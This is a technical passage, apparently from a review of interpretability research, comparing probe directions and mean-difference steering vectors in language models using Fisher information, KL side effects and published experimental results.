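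Marks and Tegmark tried a different remedy in their search for a truth direction. In statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth goes together with probability, and the correlation between the truth of a statement and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85. Adding "not" to each statement reverses the relationship, and the correlation became −0.63. Pooling equal numbers of statements from the two datasets averages their mean differences:

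Δμ_pooled = ½(Δμ_cities + Δμ_negated)

If truth shifts by 3 in both datasets while a confound shifts by 2 in the first and −2 in the second, averaging the shifts cancels the confound and leaves only truth. If the confound shifts by 2 and −1.5 instead, its average shift is 0.25, an eighth of its shift in the first dataset. Pooling the datasets also helps a probe, because the confound then varies widely within each class and the probe learns to give it less weight.

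They tested the directions by adding them to activations while the model judged whether Spanish words had been translated correctly. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it called true ones true, or the reverse. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-13B, with the false-to-true score first and the true-to-false score second.

| Training statements | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
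|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 |
| The same, plus "x is smaller than y" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 |

Adding opposite statements helped with cities but hurt with number comparisons, even though it improved the probes' accuracy in both cases. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it. Pooling "larger" and "smaller" statements may have cancelled a component that the model uses for its judgements, because true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two in this model.

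The last row shows why a steering test doesn't rule out a confound. Its training texts end in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one, and they aren't factual statements. Yet their mean difference worked nearly as well as the one from cities for making the model treat false statements as true. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish test statements, so a direction for probability can pass as a direction for truth.

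### When do the individual differences agree?

A mean difference can be stable even if it describes few of the individual pairs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects steering, using 36 multiple-choice datasets. Each dataset covered one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, they recorded the activation in layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the answer that matched the behaviour filled in, and again with the other answer. They averaged the differences over 250 questions and added this average to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions.

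On average, steering raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other one. But it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences δ_i and their mean. The other is d' along the mean difference. The two classes formed separate clusters along this line in datasets that steered well and overlapped in datasets that steered badly. Higher values of either measure went with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. The two measures are correlated, so they aren't independent explanations.

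Agreement is related to the noise formula above. When the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine is about 1/√(1 + V/‖Δμ‖²), or 0.30 when V is ten times ‖Δμ‖². Datasets with higher agreement should therefore need fewer pairs for a stable vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis that extends the paper, found that the datasets that steered well did need fewer pairs. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs. The smaller samples came from those same 500 pairs, so the cosines are somewhat higher than they would be with fresh data.

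Braun also measured separation along the directions from Fisher's rule and logistic regression. Along both, the classes barely overlapped even in the datasets that steered worst, although d' was still lower in those datasets. He concludes that separation predicts steering success whichever direction one uses. The evidence is weaker for these two directions than for the mean difference, because he measured separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 examples however they are labelled. Across the 36 datasets, d' along the mean difference also correlated significantly with d' along the logistic direction but not with d' along Fisher's direction.

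Adding the steering vector Δμ to the negative activations also moved them onto the positive ones along both classifier directions, but this was guaranteed, because it makes the two groups' average scores equal along any direction.

Braun and colleagues also varied the prompts used to compute the vectors, for example by adding five worked examples or instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but steered about equally well on average. When the prompts contained instructions and no filled-in answer, the differences from individual pairs agreed much more closely, and in most datasets ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference vector, but steering did not improve. Directional agreement therefore predicts which behaviours will steer well under one type of prompt, but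 not which type of prompt to use. The instructions probably add the same features to every difference, which raises the agreement without making the vector a better match for the behaviour.

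## What makes a direction effective for steering?

The best steering vector depends on how the later layers respond to it, and neither the labels nor the within-class covariance Σ_W contains that information. If two language models have the same first ten layers but different layers after that, the same labelled texts produce the same activations at layer 10 in both, and so the same probe vector w, mean difference Δμ and Σ_W. But adding the same vector at layer 10 could make one model's text more cheerful and leave the other's unchanged.

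### The best small push

Suppose b(h) measures the behaviour we want to steer, such as the log-odds of "wonderful" over "terrible" as the next word when the model continues from activation h. Adding a small vector δ to h changes b by about g^T δ, where g is the gradient of b, the list of rates at which b changes with each coordinate of h. Like a probe vector, g is a readout, since we take its dot product with another vector to get a number.

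The push also changes the model's other predictions. KL divergence measures the change from the old next-token distribution to the new one. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at δ = 0 and no term proportional to δ. For small pushes the quadratic term dominates:

KL ≈ ½ δ^T F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution, and δ^T F δ is the average squared change in a token's log-probability, weighted by the token's predicted probability. F is named after the same Fisher as Fisher's rule for classifiers, but it describes the model's outputs rather than the scatter of its activations.

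The best push has the largest g^T δ for a fixed ½ δ^T F δ. At the maximum, g has to be a multiple of Fδ, the gradient of the side effect. Otherwise some small change to δ would increase the effect at no extra cost. So Fδ ∝ g, and

δ ∝ F^-1 g

Fisher's rule multiplies a displacement by Σ_W^-1 to get a readout. The algebra here is the same, but multiplying by F^-1 turns a readout into a displacement.

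Let F = diag(1, 25), the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 25, and let g = (1, 2). Moving the second coordinate changes the behaviour twice as much as moving the first by the same distance, but it produces 25 times the KL. The table compares four pushes, each scaled to a KL of 0.5.

| Direction | Push | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.20) | 0.40 |
| (1, 2), along g | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.50 |
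| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.08), along F^-1 g | (0.93, 0.07) | 1.08 |

At the same KL, the best push has about 2.2 times the effect of a push along g. A push along g would produce 4.7 times as much KL to reach the same effect. The coordinate the model is most sensitive to is also the worst one to push. If g were (1, 0), an eigenvector of F, the best push would point along g and the correction would make no difference.

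When the KL is computed on the steered prompt, it includes the change that the researcher wants. Ideally, steering towards female words would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the total KL also minimises the unwanted part if the concept factorises in this way, with the same odds of the female word in every pair. Picozzi (2026) instead averages F over unrelated prompts in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*.

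### Computing F at the last layer and before it

At the last layer, F follows from the softmax formula, p(y) ∝ exp(λ^T γ(y)). Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary. Its gradient is the average unembedding vector m, weighted by the predicted probabilities p(y), and its matrix of second derivatives is

F = Σ p(y) (γ(y) − m)(γ(y) − m)^T

F is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's predicted token probabilities, so it changes with the context. The causal inner product uses the same covariance but weights every token equally, so it stays fixed.

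Entesari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) that δ^T F δ is the variance of the changes in the token scores. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 and steering raises one score by 1, the variance is 0.25. The predicted KL is half the variance, 0.125, and the exact value is 0.120.

Both groups build steering methods on this matrix, F. Park and colleagues call adding a probe vector w directly to an activation a "type mismatch", because the probe vector is a readout. Their method solves Fδ = εw for a step δ, with ε small, then takes the step, recomputes F and repeats. Entesari and colleagues search for steering vectors δ that increase a reward score, with ½ δ^T F δ as the penalty. In a long response, steering one token also changes the text that later tokens depend on. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for a response of fixed length,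 ignoring this indirect effect causes an error in the penalty's gradient that shrinks with the square of the size of δ.

For earlier layers, the calculation also needs the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the final activation changes with each coordinate of h. A small push δ arrives at the last layer as Jδ, so

F = J^T F_last J and g = J^T g_last

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas to steer from intermediate layers. Picozzi checked the predicted KL for small pushes in 11 models, at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth. The ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224 over 99 measurements. The formula also worked for a practical intervention, removing single SAE latents. In his test on a 410-million-parameter model, the predicted and actual KL had a rank correlation of 0.997.

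F is very uneven in practice. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue was about 10^8 times the smallest, and that only about 18 of the 768 dimensions carried appreciable weight. This causes a problem for F^-1. Suppose the earlier example had a third coordinate with F = 0.0001 and g = 0.01. The best push would then be (1, 0.08, 100), almost entirely along a coordinate that barely affects the behaviour. The quadratic formula predicts that such a long push changes the behaviour little, but the formula is not guaranteed to hold that far out.

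Researchers therefore usually solve (F + αI)δ ∝ g instead, with a small positive α. With α = 1, the push in the example becomes (0.5, 0.08, 0.01). A very large α gives a push along g, much as a heavy penalty moves a probe's direction towards Δμ.

### Why the mean difference can still steer well

The mean difference Δμ is the best small push only if FΔμ ∝ g, where g is the gradient and F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the activations. For an ideal classifier with weights w, Δμ ∝ Σ_W w, where Σ_W is the within-class covariance. The mean difference would therefore be the best small push if the probe matched the gradient (w ∝ g) and F were a multiple of Σ_W^-1. The condition on F would mean that predictions are least sensitive along the directions in which activations vary most.

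*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares how fast a model's outputs change along differences between pairs of real activations and along random directions. From layer 3 onwards, outputs were more sensitive to the real differences, even when the random directions had the same covariance as the activations. Greater sensitivity increases side effects as well as the intended effect, so this result doesn't show that the difference in means, Δμ, is an efficient steering direction.

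There is still good reason to expect Δμ to work. During training, activations varied along Δμ whenever the concept varied, and the training objective rewarded later layers for using that variation to predict text. It gave them no comparable incentive to respond consistently to directions along which activations hardly ever vary.

Adding the full Δμ also tends to leave an activation close to those the model normally produces, since adding Δμ to the average negative activation gives exactly the average positive one. Nothing in the formula for F^-1 g keeps the result close to natural activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in distinct basins, regions towards which the later layers pull nearby activations, and that steering moves activations from one basin to another. Adjusting the steering strength for each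 activation so that it reached the other basin made the model more likely to produce the target language than a fixed strength did.

At the last layer, Park and colleagues found that adding a mean difference (Δμ) often kept the total probability of the concept's word pairs steady, so little probability moved to unrelated words. The ranking of the other words could still change a lot. The side effects of using Δμ at earlier layers also seem moderate. At equal effect in GPT-2 Small, it caused a median of 1.4 times as much off-target KL as the method of Wang and colleagues.

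### Where the small-push picture fails

**Large steps.** The computed direction seems to stay accurate at larger steps than the predicted KL does. Picozzi used F to predict the ratio between the KL from a push along g and the KL from the best push with equal effect. On average, the measured ratio was 0.92 of the prediction for the smallest of three push sizes and 0.76 for the largest. Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate, then tested much larger steps on small synthetic models. The median step was 82 to 1,183 times the radius, depending on the model, but the computed direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact best one. Real networks have more complicated later layers, so methods for them usually recompute g and F along the way. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) more cautiously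 limits the steering strength with a bound on the KL that includes the second derivatives of the later layers.

When the model is saturated, meaning nearly certain of the next token, F is close to zero at the last layer, so the formula predicts a KL close to zero for almost any push. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and a push raises the second token's score by 6. The formula predicts a KL of 0.18, but the second token's probability rises to 0.80 and the actual KL is 1.55. The formula can also overestimate the KL. With two equally likely tokens and a push of 4, it predicts 2.0, but the actual KL is 1.3.

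F^-1 is also unreliable when the prediction is nearly certain. Park and colleagues give the example of a context where only "father" and "uncle" have appreciable probability. The covariance there contains no variation between male and female words, so Fδ = εw has no solution. Adding αI to F makes the equation solvable, and the first steps spread the probability over more tokens until F contains that variation again.

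**Normalisation.** Normalisation discards an activation's overall length. If h = (4, 0), adding 4 to the second coordinate turns the activation by 45°, adding 40 turns it by 84°, and adding 400 turns it by 89°. Increasing the push therefore has less and less additional effect on later layers. Larger pushes also shrink everything else in the normalised activation. In this example, the first coordinate falls from 0.71 to 0.10 and then to 0.01 after normalisation. The gradient at h describes only the effect of small pushes.

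### Can different vectors produce the same behaviour?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that behaviour can't single out one steering vector. Let J now be the Jacobian from the activation to the token scores. If some vector v_0 satisfies Jv_0 = 0, then

J(v + v_0) = Jv

and adding v_0 to a steering vector v leaves the first-order effect unchanged. The vectors v + 2v_0, v + 3v_0 and so on work equally well, so there are infinitely many equivalent directions.

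The proof assumes that the later layers are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that at least some pushes affect the output. It also treats the response as linear in the push. The most important condition is that J has a nontrivial null space, meaning that Jv_0 = 0 for some nonzero v_0. J differs between prompts, so two vectors that differ by v_0 are equivalent on every prompt only if v_0 is in the null space of J for every prompt.

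It is unclear whether real models meet this condition exactly. Moving along some directions doesn't change the output of normalisation, but Wang and colleagues point out that exact null directions don't build up from layer to layer, because the residual stream carries each vector past the normalisation step. Their measurements of F still show many directions with almost no effect. It is safer to conclude that many different vectors are nearly equivalent when the pushes are small.

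The paper's experiments use mean differences as steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Adding this vector changed the average scores by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2. They also compared steering with each mean difference to steering with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on the trait.

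These tests don't show that the extra vectors lie in a null space. The researchers estimated its size from the covariance of the activations rather than from the Jacobian, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two agree. When they made the extra vector as long as the steering vector, it changed the token scores considerably. For formality in Llama, steering moved the vector of scores by a distance of 119, and the extra vector moved it by another 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the two distances were 113 and 118.

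They also report that adding the extra vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But this is expected even without a null space, because the replacement removes the steering vector's effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance for formality in Llama is √(119² + 64²) ≈ 135, close to the measured 137. The results therefore support the claim that the classifier scores are similar, which is much weaker than the claim that the outputs are identical.

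### Do models respond more to contrastive directions than to random ones?

In Llama, the mean differences moved the token scores 1.2 to 1.9 times as far as random vectors of the same length. In Qwen, the two moved the scores about equally far. Perturbation experiments study such differences more systematically by pushing an activation in various directions and measuring the response later in the model.

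How disruptive a direction seems depends on the random directions it is compared with. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that SAE reconstruction errors no longer seemed unusually disruptive when compared with a better random baseline. It also found that directions from SAEs with fewer active latents per token had a greater influence on the output.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) took last-token activations at layer 2 from 30 short web texts. They rotated each activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards the mean differences for wealth and gender moved the later activation further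 than rotating towards random directions on at least 63% of the texts at every angle.

Their main test compares pure directions with mixtures. If x_1 and x_2 are the parts of a push along two orthogonal directions, they model the response as a function of

w_1|x_1|^p + w_2|x_2|^p

where w_1 and w_2 are the sensitivities to the two directions. With p = 2 and equal sensitivities, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same push length as either pure direction. With p = 2.3, the mixture has to be about 5% longer, and as p grows without limit the figure approaches 41%. A value above 2 means that the model responds more readily to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

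| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences from matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Decoder vectors of the most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Vectors optimised to change a later layer (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Mean differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

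The mean differences between random texts are the most informative control, because they have the covariance of real activations but represent no concept. The result for matched prompts also held in five other models and with KL divergence as the measure of the response. p fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the mean differences towards random directions.

These results show a limit of F, because the quadratic form δ^T F δ corresponds to p = 2. If two orthogonal eigenvectors of F have the same eigenvalue, δ^T F δ is the same for every mixture of them of the same length, so F can't distinguish the pure directions from the mixtures. A d-dimensional matrix also has at most d orthogonal eigenvectors, while superposition requires the network to handle more than d features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network computing with that many features has to suppress interference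 between them, and that p > 2 is a sign of this suppression.

They also suggest that the plateaus could reflect a general robustness learned in training, or that the later layers could return activations to a curved surface on which natural activations lie. Plausible features have p above 2, but a high p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

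## How far apart are the best probe and the best steering direction in experiments?

In most published comparisons, adding the mean difference Δμ changes a model's behaviour more than adding the weights of a classifier trained on the same examples, even though the classifier detects the concept at least as well. The size of this advantage is harder to establish because the early comparisons added the two vectors at different lengths, and adding a longer vector usually has larger effects and larger side effects.

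### Early comparisons at unequal strength

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, rather than on the residual stream, to tell true answers from false ones. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and added ασθ to those heads' outputs during generation. Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is a strength tuned separately for each direction. The paper's score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" every time.

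| Direction | α | Score | KL on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Steering with the mean difference gained 11.8 points and steering with the probe weights gained 4.3, but the mean difference also caused 4.5 times as much KL. For small pushes, KL grows with the square of the push's length, so matching the probe's KL of 0.06 would mean dividing the length of the mean-difference push by about 2.1. If the gain shrank in proportion, 5.6 points would remain. This estimate is rough because the score rises and then falls as the strength increases, but it suggests that much of the mean difference's advantage came from pushing harder. Li and colleagues also report that the mean difference tolerated stronger pushes, which is itself useful.

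The values of α understate the difference in length. An ideal classifier gives more weight to directions with little scatter, so σ is smaller along its weights than along Δμ, and the same α adds a shorter vector.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing a steering strength by reversing the sign of the activation's component along the chosen direction, measured from the average activation. The mean difference again affected the outputs most, although the effects in the middle layers were fairly small. But this reversal moves the activation by twice that component, so it makes larger changes along directions where activations vary more.

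Marks and Tegmark found the largest gap in these early comparisons, with city statements in LLaMA-2-13B. The effects were 0.77 and 0.90 for the mean difference and 0.13 and 0.19 for logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements with very similar accuracy.

Their scaling rule contributes to this gap. They scale each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the probe score of the average true one. For logistic regression with weights w, this makes the push

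θ = (w^T Δμ / w^T w) w

which is the projection of Δμ onto w. Its length is ‖Δμ‖ cos(w, Δμ). A mean-difference probe uses Δμ as its weights, so the same rule returns Δμ at full length. The logistic push is therefore shorter than Δμ unless the two directions coincide, and the part of it that lies along Δμ is shorter still, by another factor of the cosine. In the two-channel example, Δμ = (3, 0) and w points along (1, 2), so the push is (0.6, 1.2). It moves the activation only a fifth as far along Δμ as Δμ does.

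If the model responded only to movement along Δμ, and in proportion to it, a cosine of about 0.45 between the probe and Δμ would explain the whole gap in the 13-billion-parameter model. Probes on language models often have a cosine with Δμ that is this small or smaller.

However, the rule does make both pushes raise the logistic probe's score by the same amount, w^T Δμ, and one still changed the model's judgements about five times as much as the other. The probe's score therefore poorly predicts how the model will judge a steered activation, regardless of how the pushes' lengths should be set.

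In the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the gap disappears. Trained on city statements, logistic regression scored 0.55 for making false statements pass as true and 0.99 for making true statements pass as false, while the mean difference scored 0.58 and 0.89. The mean difference did better at making false statements pass as true for all five training sets, but logistic regression did better at the reverse for three of them. Several of these scores are close to 1, which leaves little room for a difference. The two directions may also lie closer together in the larger model, which would make the push along the logistic regression direction longer.

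### Seven behaviours in a chat model

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector. Their theorem concerns contrast pairs with activations h₊ and h₋, and looks for the vector v that minimises the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The solution is the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋, because a mean minimises squared error. This holds under any inner product, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. But the error measures only the distance between steered activations and positive ones and doesn't account for the later layers, so the theorem can't show that v has the largest effect on behaviour or the smallest side effects.

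Their experiments cover seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave higher accuracy than the classifier's weights for all seven behaviours. The gap ranged from 8 points for corrigibility (90% against 82%) to 44 points for self-awareness (80% against 36%).

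Length is a problem here too. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to the standard deviation along its direction, then chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each method. In their plot of the corrigibility activations, the classifier's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as Δμ but was much shorter.

A smaller push from the classifier's vector would also fit the results on questions where the model already preferred the right answer. On those questions, the mean difference, Δμ, lowered the average probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. Adding Δμ to an activation that is already positive moves it beyond the positive examples.

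Length can't explain all of their results, though. On open-ended questions, they steered with multipliers of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how well each response matched the behaviour. The gap between the two ratings was larger with the mean difference for four behaviours and larger with the classifier for the other three. For corrigibility, the gap was 7.6 points with the classifier and 2.3 with the mean difference.

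### A path from the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare directions at equal side effect. Earlier comparisons, including the benchmark AxBench, mostly tested fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker also test the directions in between, using the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)^-1 Δμ

with every vector scaled to length 1. Along an axis where the within-class variance is e, this formula divides the component of Δμ by e + λ. If λ is very large, it divides every component by nearly the same number, and w_λ points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, the components along high-variance axes shrink relative to the others, and w_λ approaches Fisher's rule if Σ_W has an inverse.

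They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because this variance differs greatly between models. τ is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. In the two-channel example, τ is 0.585. The direction there is (1, 2) at λ = 0, and its cosine with Δμ is 0.45. At λ = τ the direction is (1, 0.41) and the cosine is 0.93, and at λ = 10τ they are (1, 0.05) and 0.999.

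Variance is far more uneven in language model activations than in this example. A few axes have variances far above τ, so even at λ = τ the formula removes most of Δμ along them. The cosine between Δμ and the directions near the best probe was only 0.25 to 0.46.

They had fewer examples than coordinates, so their Σ_W has no inverse. At the smallest values of λ, the family therefore approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside the span of the within-class scatter, like the readout (1, 1) in the earlier four-example case. They did not train logistic probes, so their results apply to trained probes only to the extent that those probes resemble members of this family.

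The researchers tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer slightly before the middle. They used TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false for truthfulness, and 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp for sentiment. They computed w_λ for 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus Δμ itself, and evaluated every direction on held-out questions and reviews.

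To steer, they added a‖h‖w_λ to the activation, where a is the steering strength. For truthfulness, they measured the effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words over eight negative ones after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

The side effect K is the KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering, averaged over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they set a budget equal to the K that Δμ caused at one chosen strength. They steered with every direction at six strengths and interpolated in √K to estimate each direction's effect at that budget.

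### Where probing and steering peak

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At Δμ, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ.

The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of Δμ at the same budget. For the "best λ", the researchers chose λ on half of the held-out data and measured the effect on the other half. The last two columns come from a control experiment with matched texts.

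| Concept, model | Probing peak | Steering peak | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at best λ | Matched, λ = τ | Matched, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
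| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the best probe steered 21 to 64% as strongly as Δμ. No intermediate direction was clearly better than Δμ. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just below the 10% minimum Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

In the initial results for sentiment, by contrast, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better.

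The choice of texts explains much of this. In the original sentiment runs, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, but steering began after the first 24 words and the added phrase. In the control, the directions came from the steering prompt itself, at the token where steering begins. The direction at λ = τ then had only 22 to 54% of the effect of Δμ, and the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. A mean difference computed on one kind of text is probably not the best one for another, and the intermediate directions may have made up for part of the mismatch.

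In the matched result for truthfulness in Gemma, the gain of 87% comes mostly from Δμ itself becoming weaker. Δμ's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when the control removed an instruction from the prompt. The truthfulness control also changed the separator between question and answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

Gemma is also the clearest case of a poor probe that steers. Steering along its mean difference for truthfulness worked, although that direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe. For Gaussian scores, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.3, compared with 2.6 for the best probe. A likely reason is that some axes in Gemma have enormous variance. A chance difference between the class averages along such an axis can make up most of the length of Δμ. That component dominates the probe's score but has little effect on the model's behaviour.

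Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. They call the directions within one standard error of the best a plateau. The steering plateau lay further towards Δμ than the probing plateau in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two plateaus overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where Δμ did not steer the model at all. Neighbouring layers share most of their information, so the 60 results are far from independent.

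The advantage of intermediate directions varied more. With the original texts, they beat Δμ on sentiment at every layer where Δμ steered, but on truthfulness only at some layers, including layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA but not the main layer, 14.

Rotating the activation towards w_λ, instead of adding w_λ to it, gave the same order of peaks. Steering again peaked closer to Δμ than probing did in the four cases where the rotation reached the budget. In LLaMA and Qwen, intermediate directions now also beat Δμ on truthfulness. But for these directions, the rotation's gate opened more on the task prompts than on the neutral sentences, so the steering was stronger than the budget suggests.

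The separation was weaker for a third concept, "unknown". The models answered 4,000 short factual questions from PopQA six times each, and Δμ was the mean difference between questions they never answered correctly and questions they answered correctly at least once. Steering towards "unknown" made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts. The increase in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma was 44, 30 and 18 percentage points with Δμ, and 32, 28 and 18 points with the best probe at the same side effect, so only LLaMA shows a clear gap. The models had already declined to answer most of the questions without a correct answer before steering, so this direction mainly separates declining from answering correctly.

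The pushes in all the main runs were very small. The budgets for truthfulness and sentiment were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, roughly a hundredth of the KL of 0.27 that Li and colleagues accepted for their mean difference, though in a different model and on different text. The steering peak stayed at 3τ or above when Sadeghi and Becker varied the budget from a quarter to four times its value, but even the largest of these budgets allows only gentle steering. Measurements on neutral sentences also reveal little about damage to the task itself or to a long generated answer. The answer margin can change without the model picking a different answer. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker also computed and tested the directions on questions from the same dataset.

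### Does only the part along the mean difference matter?

Sadeghi and Becker test a simple explanation of the steering curve. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the component of a push along Δμ. Then at equal side effect

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a_λ is the strength at which w_λ uses up the budget. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the budget allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as Δμ, so the predicted effects are well below 1. In the terms of the previous section, the formula assumes that the gradient g of the behaviour is a multiple of Δμ. An intermediate direction can then beat Δμ only by causing less KL per unit of length.

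The formula correctly predicts where steering peaks in all six cases, and its correlation with the measured curve was between 0.91 and 1.00. Both curves rise steeply from the probe end, which makes a high correlation easy to get, so comparing the values is a stricter test. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the formula predicts effects of 0.38 at τ, 0.74 at 10τ and 0.96 at 100τ, and the measured effects were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. The match was similar in Qwen.

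The prediction was less accurate elsewhere. For sentiment at 100τ, it was 1.12 in LLaMA and 1.19 in Qwen, but the measured effects were 1.29 and 1.51, so the part of the push orthogonal to Δμ must also have changed the behaviour. In Gemma the prediction was too low throughout, by about half at 10τ for truthfulness. If a large part of Gemma's Δμ has no effect on behaviour, that part lowers the cosine of every other direction with Δμ without making those directions worse at steering.

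The family covers only one path through a space of thousands of dimensions, and the best steering direction may lie off it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) instead uses a direction trained on the outcomes of interventions as its reference. It finds this direction with distributed alignment search, the swapping method that Tigges and colleagues applied to sentiment. The experiment, run on Llama-2-7B, takes the component along a candidate direction from a prompt about a person born in, say, the 1980s and puts it into a prompt about someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, the predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. Natural activations determine the size of the change, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a steering strength. The paper argues that unpenalised probes favour directions that fail such tests. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's results, since a penalty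 moves a probe towards Δμ.

### Carrying the two vectors into another model

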